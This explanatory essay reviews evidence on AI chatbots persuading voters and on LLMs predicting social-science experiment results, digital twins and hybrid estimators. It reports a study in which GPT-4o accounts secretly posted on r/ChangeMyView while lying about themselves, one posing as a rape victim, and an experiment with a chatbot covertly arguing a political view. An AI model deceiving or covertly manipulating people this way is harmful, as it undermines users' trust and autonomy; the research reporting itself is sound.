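A growing number of campaigns used AI agents to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, used them even though he describes himself as personally "pretty against AI". The group Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that its AI assistant had texted more than 1.1 million people in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race and that over 10,000 of them, or about 1%, had replied.

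A rough sum shows what this means for an election. The figures are illustrative:

average change across all voters = effect per conversation × share of voters who have one

If a conversation moves a voter by 10 points and 1% of voters have one, the average voter moves by 0.1 points. An advert that moves its viewers by 0.85 points, the average in tests from the 2020 presidential race, would move the average voter by 0.43 points if half of voters watched it. The advert is less than a tenth as persuasive per person but has about four times the total effect. Both estimates of persuasion come from surveys and so are probably too high. This calculation also treats every reply as a full conversation and ignores fading. If only a seventh of the chatbot's effect lasted until polling day, the average voter would have moved by about 0.014 points.

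The effect on an election depends heavily on how many people chatbots reach. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll by Change Research in which 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. If conversations moved those voters by an average of 10 points, the average shift among all registered voters would be 1.5 points, enough to decide many elections. But these people would be consulting an ordinary chatbot, which would have such an effect only if somebody had told it to persuade them.

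### Looking for effects in the world

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now, and that they are not. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have already agreed to pay attention. In the midterms, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters its chatbots texted had replied. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also points to covert foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations gained a real audience.

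The reply rates are good evidence that campaigns struggle to start conversations, but the election results are much weaker evidence about how persuasive those conversations are. An AI-generated advert is not a conversation, so the studies of chatbots give no reason to expect it to persuade better than a consultant's advert. And if 1% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and the conversation moves them by 10 points, the expected swing is 0.1 points, which is too small to detect given a polling error of four points. The results would have looked the same if the conversations had no effect. They are evidence against a large swing across the whole electorate, but the low reply rates already made that unlikely.

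Linch also gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and ranks current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch's definition of persuasion is much broader than what the experiments tested. It includes building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people, so an AI could beat canvassers in a 14-minute chat and still rank below professionals overall. The apparent lack of real-world effects is also hard to check, particularly where successful persuasion would be covert.

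Some evidence points the other way. Linch describes a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts appear to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's users. The readers were unpaid, but they had come to the forum for debate, and the accounts lied about themselves; one posed as a rape victim.

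In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues, including Hewitt's co-authors Adam Berinsky and David Rand, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Tadepalli reports that the effects were several times as large as those of typical political adverts. This shows that chatbots can persuade people on more than obscure policies about which they hold weak opinions. But the researchers had recruited people to have the conversation, as in the donation test, so neither study resolves the objection about attention.

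### A chatbot that argues in secret

The closest test of that objection is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other versions behaved normally, but one group using them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

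Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Part of the difference arose because the covert chatbot rarely discussed a basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people using it had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject. But even among people with whom the chatbot did argue its side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Its remarks on the subject were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

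Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some of the covert remarks were made weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark within a day of that survey, although the researchers warn against interpreting this comparison as causal.

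The experiment gave a cautious instruction to models that had not been specially trained to persuade. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but it would risk losing the audience it wanted to influence, because users rated even the cautious version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

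## Can language models predict the results of social science experiments?

Campaigns could avoid most of the cost of testing messages if an LLM could predict the results. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 can do this. They released *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* as a working paper in 2024, and *Nature* published the final version in July 2026.

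The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had filed their plans in advance, so the collection should contain fewer fluke results than an ordinary set of published studies.

### How a simulated experiment works

GPT-4 played the part of the participants:

1. The prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, gender, education and party.
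2. It then gave the text that real participants in one condition had read, followed by the survey question.
3. GPT-4 estimated how this person would answer.
4. The team repeated this for many profiles and with many wordings of the instructions, because an LLM's answers can change with small changes in a prompt.
5. They averaged the answers in each condition and subtracted one average from the other.

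Suppose an experiment tests whether a paragraph about journey times raises support for a new railway, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. For a 52-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, the model predicts 41 without the paragraph and 49 with it. For a 29-year-old Democratic teacher in Oregon, it predicts 70 without and 74 with. The average is 55.5 without the paragraph and 61.5 with it, so the predicted effect is 6 points. A real simulation would use many more profiles.

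Some mistakes cancel out in the subtraction. If the model overestimates every Republican's hostility to railways by 10 points in both conditions, the predicted effect is still 6 points. A model can therefore be good at predicting how a message will change people's views even if it estimates the views themselves poorly.

### How accurate the predictions were

GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at r = 0.85. They were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology writes in an article about the study that combining the model's forecasts with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

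A separate team had obtained a similar result for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

### Had GPT-4 memorized the results?

GPT-4's training data may have included articles about these experiments, so the team separately analyzed studies that were still unpublished when the training data ended. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for these studies and 0.74 for those already published. If GPT-4 had been recalling results, it should have done better on the published studies. The two groups contain different experiments, so the gap does not show that unfamiliar studies are easier to predict. The *Nature* version also found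 high correlations for studies that were neither published nor posted online by the training cutoff.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing LLMs with human participants. Of these, only the study by Hewitt and Ashokkumar compared the model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions of the same results.

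Familiar wording can still make a model seem more accurate than it is. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that LLMs' ratings then matched people's less closely, by an amount that varied between models. This doesn't contradict the prediction study, because they compared ratings of scenarios rather than treatment effects. But it suggests that researchers should test a model on material it can't have seen.

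In *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Miller (2025) reports Hewitt's view that newer models are harder to vet because their training data include more recent studies and some can search the web. Testing them may require an archive of experiments that have never been online.

### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In the working paper, the team got the closest match to the real effects by multiplying its predictions by about 0.56, which cut the typical error from 10.9 percentage points to 5.3. The correlation could still be high because r doesn't change when every prediction is too large by the same factor.

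A researcher can apply the same correction to a new experiment, but the right multiplier may differ for another topic or model. Even after correction, the error is more than twice the average effect of the adverts in the Swayable archive, so a campaign cannot use such a forecast to tell whether its advert works.

### Choosing between similar messages

The team also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions on the same outcome. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

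One likely reason is that interventions with the same aim often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. If each prediction equals the real effect plus unrelated noise, then

r = spread of real effects / √(spread² + noise²)

where spread and noise are standard deviations. With a spread of 10 points and noise of 6.2, r is 0.85. With the same noise and a spread of 2 points, it falls to 0.31. These numbers are invented, and noise may be smaller among similar messages because a mistake about the topic would affect all of them alike. But they show why a correlation across 70 very different experiments says little about how well a model can choose between fifty adverts for one candidate.

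Even a weak forecast can be useful when it costs almost nothing. If predictions correlated with real effects at 0.3, the advert that a model ranked first out of fifty would be about 34% more persuasive than the average one, compared with 115% for the true best. A campaign could also use the model to shortlist adverts and test only those on people.

GPT-4 predicted effects within each group fairly well, with somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples, but it was poor at predicting differences between groups, such as whether a message would work better on women than on men. This can happen because most messages affect different groups similarly. For example, if a message's true effect is 4 points for women and 5 for men, a prediction of 4.5 for both is nearly right but doesn't help anyone decide whom to target.

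### Uses and risks

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and their co-authors surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw. They also used their archives to examine three applications:

- **Pilot testing.** Researchers can simulate a study before running it, to see which designs look promising.
- **Choosing interventions.** They can rank many candidates and spend their money on testing the best.
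- **Finding studies to replicate.** A published effect that is far from the forecast may be a fluke, so it may be a good one to run again.

Hewitt told Miller that if he were designing a study to change attitudes about climate or increase trust in vaccines, he "would definitely first simulate that experiment" and use the results to add to his intuition. He thought trust in the model matters less when the model only helps to choose conditions or word a question. For most other uses, he did not think researchers yet had enough evidence to know when to trust a model, and he wanted better estimates of how uncertain each prediction is.

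The researchers also considered misuse. A model that can rank helpful messages by their likely effect could help someone rank harmful ones.

A less obvious risk of pilot testing with simulations is that they may show effects that don't exist in people. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 really work, then taking the highest figure in both cases, about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones would appear significant in the simulation. Fewer than a tenth of the ideas that appeared significant would work, so the researcher might as well have picked at random. Ranking ideas by predicted effect size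 should work better than selecting the significant ones, although small differences in rank will mean little.

### Imitating a particular person

Some researchers and companies build "digital twins" by giving an LLM a great deal of information about one real person, with the aim of having it answer as that person would. This differs from predicting an average effect. A model that gives everyone in a group the same answer, say 55 in the control group and 58 in the treatment group, could predict the average treatment effect perfectly without capturing any of the differences between people.

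In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and on digital twins built from those answers. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people.

The twins' accuracy score was 0.748, where 1 means that every answer matches exactly. Random answers scored 0.629. The same LLM scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only basic demographics. Adding hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and economic preferences therefore barely improved accuracy, though it raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. The twins were also too similar to one another, relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than real people.

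A more recent paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), gives a better picture of how much detailed information about people can improve predictions. Willer, who worked on the prediction study, is a co-author. The team had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the latest version, they used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, on other participants' answers to the same questions.

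| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with both | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

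Given only demographics, even a leading 2026 model did little better than guessing the most common answer for everybody. Given an interview and a survey, it came within seven percentage points of people's consistency with themselves. Peng and colleagues found that extra information barely helped, but their tasks were different. The interviews covered people's lives and views on social issues, much like the General Social Survey, whereas the twins were tested on new studies on subjects as varied as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. Rich information probably helps most when it is close to the question. It did not improve Park and colleagues' simulations of economic games with real money.

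Their results also show that models other than GPT-4 can exaggerate effects. Across five experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 overestimated effects when it had only demographics. Adding the interviews and surveys removed about 46% of the excess, with a wide confidence interval from 27% to 73%.

Training on past experiments is another way to improve simulations. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and fine-tuned open models on them. On studies left out of the training, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of people's answers 36% more closely. A closer match is useful, but it does not by itself mean that a model ranks treatments better.

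Polling is a different problem because a pollster needs to know the level of opinion, not how it differs from a control group's. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal. In the prediction study, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate for Republicans, but it was predicting changes in opinion, so any error that was the same in both conditions would have cancelled out.

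### When simulated answers count as evidence

Hullman and colleagues accept that simulations can help researchers decide what to study, but they object to using simulated answers in place of human ones to confirm a hypothesis, even when the model has done well on similar studies. This substitution is safe only if the model has not trained on the scenarios of interest and its errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

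The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a model overestimates Republicans' donations by $1 and underestimates Democrats' by $1. If the sample is evenly split, the model's estimate of the average donation is right, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $2. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. GPT-4's errors must also have differed between the treatment and control conditions, since it exaggerated the effects.

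This is compatible with the uses that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and their co-authors emphasize, since a researcher who simulates a pilot will still go on to test people. But it means that a correlation of 0.85 in other experiments doesn't justify skipping that test.

Bickley objects that a model can predict how people respond without explaining why. The lack of an explanation hardly matters for some purposes, such as finding out which advert works best for a campaign, but it makes it difficult to know when the predictions will stop working. Bickley expects them to be less reliable for emerging issues, fast-moving events and communities that are poorly represented online. He also points out that companies can change or retire a model such as GPT-4, which prevents others from repeating the research. The *Nature* study partly addresses this problem because it found high correlations with open models,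 which anyone can keep a copy of.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is generally sceptical of simulated participants but separates measurement from forecasting. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to voters, and the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. A predicted treatment effect is a forecast in this sense if someone later runs the experiment, whereas a simulated poll that nobody checks against real people is never tested.

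Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. In the method that David Broska, one of Hullman's co-authors, has developed for experiments, the model predicts the answers of the real participants as well as those of a much larger simulated group:

adjusted average = human average − λ × (model's average for the real participants − model's average for the larger group)

Suppose 500 people give an average rating of 52. The model predicts an average of 60 for those people and 59 for 20,000 other profiles. The model is 8 points too high, but subtracting one of its averages from the other removes the bias they share. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that the 500 people happened to be slightly more favourable than the population. If λ, the weight given to the model, is 0.5, the method subtracts half a point, and the adjusted average is 51.5. The method chooses λ to make the estimate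 as precise as possible, so a model that predicts badly gets little weight.

So far the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such methods improve precision, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and predictions. Better models should increase the gains, but some of the variation in people's answers may be impossible for any model to predict. A researcher who has recruited enough people to measure the model's bias reliably may already have enough to answer the original question without the model.
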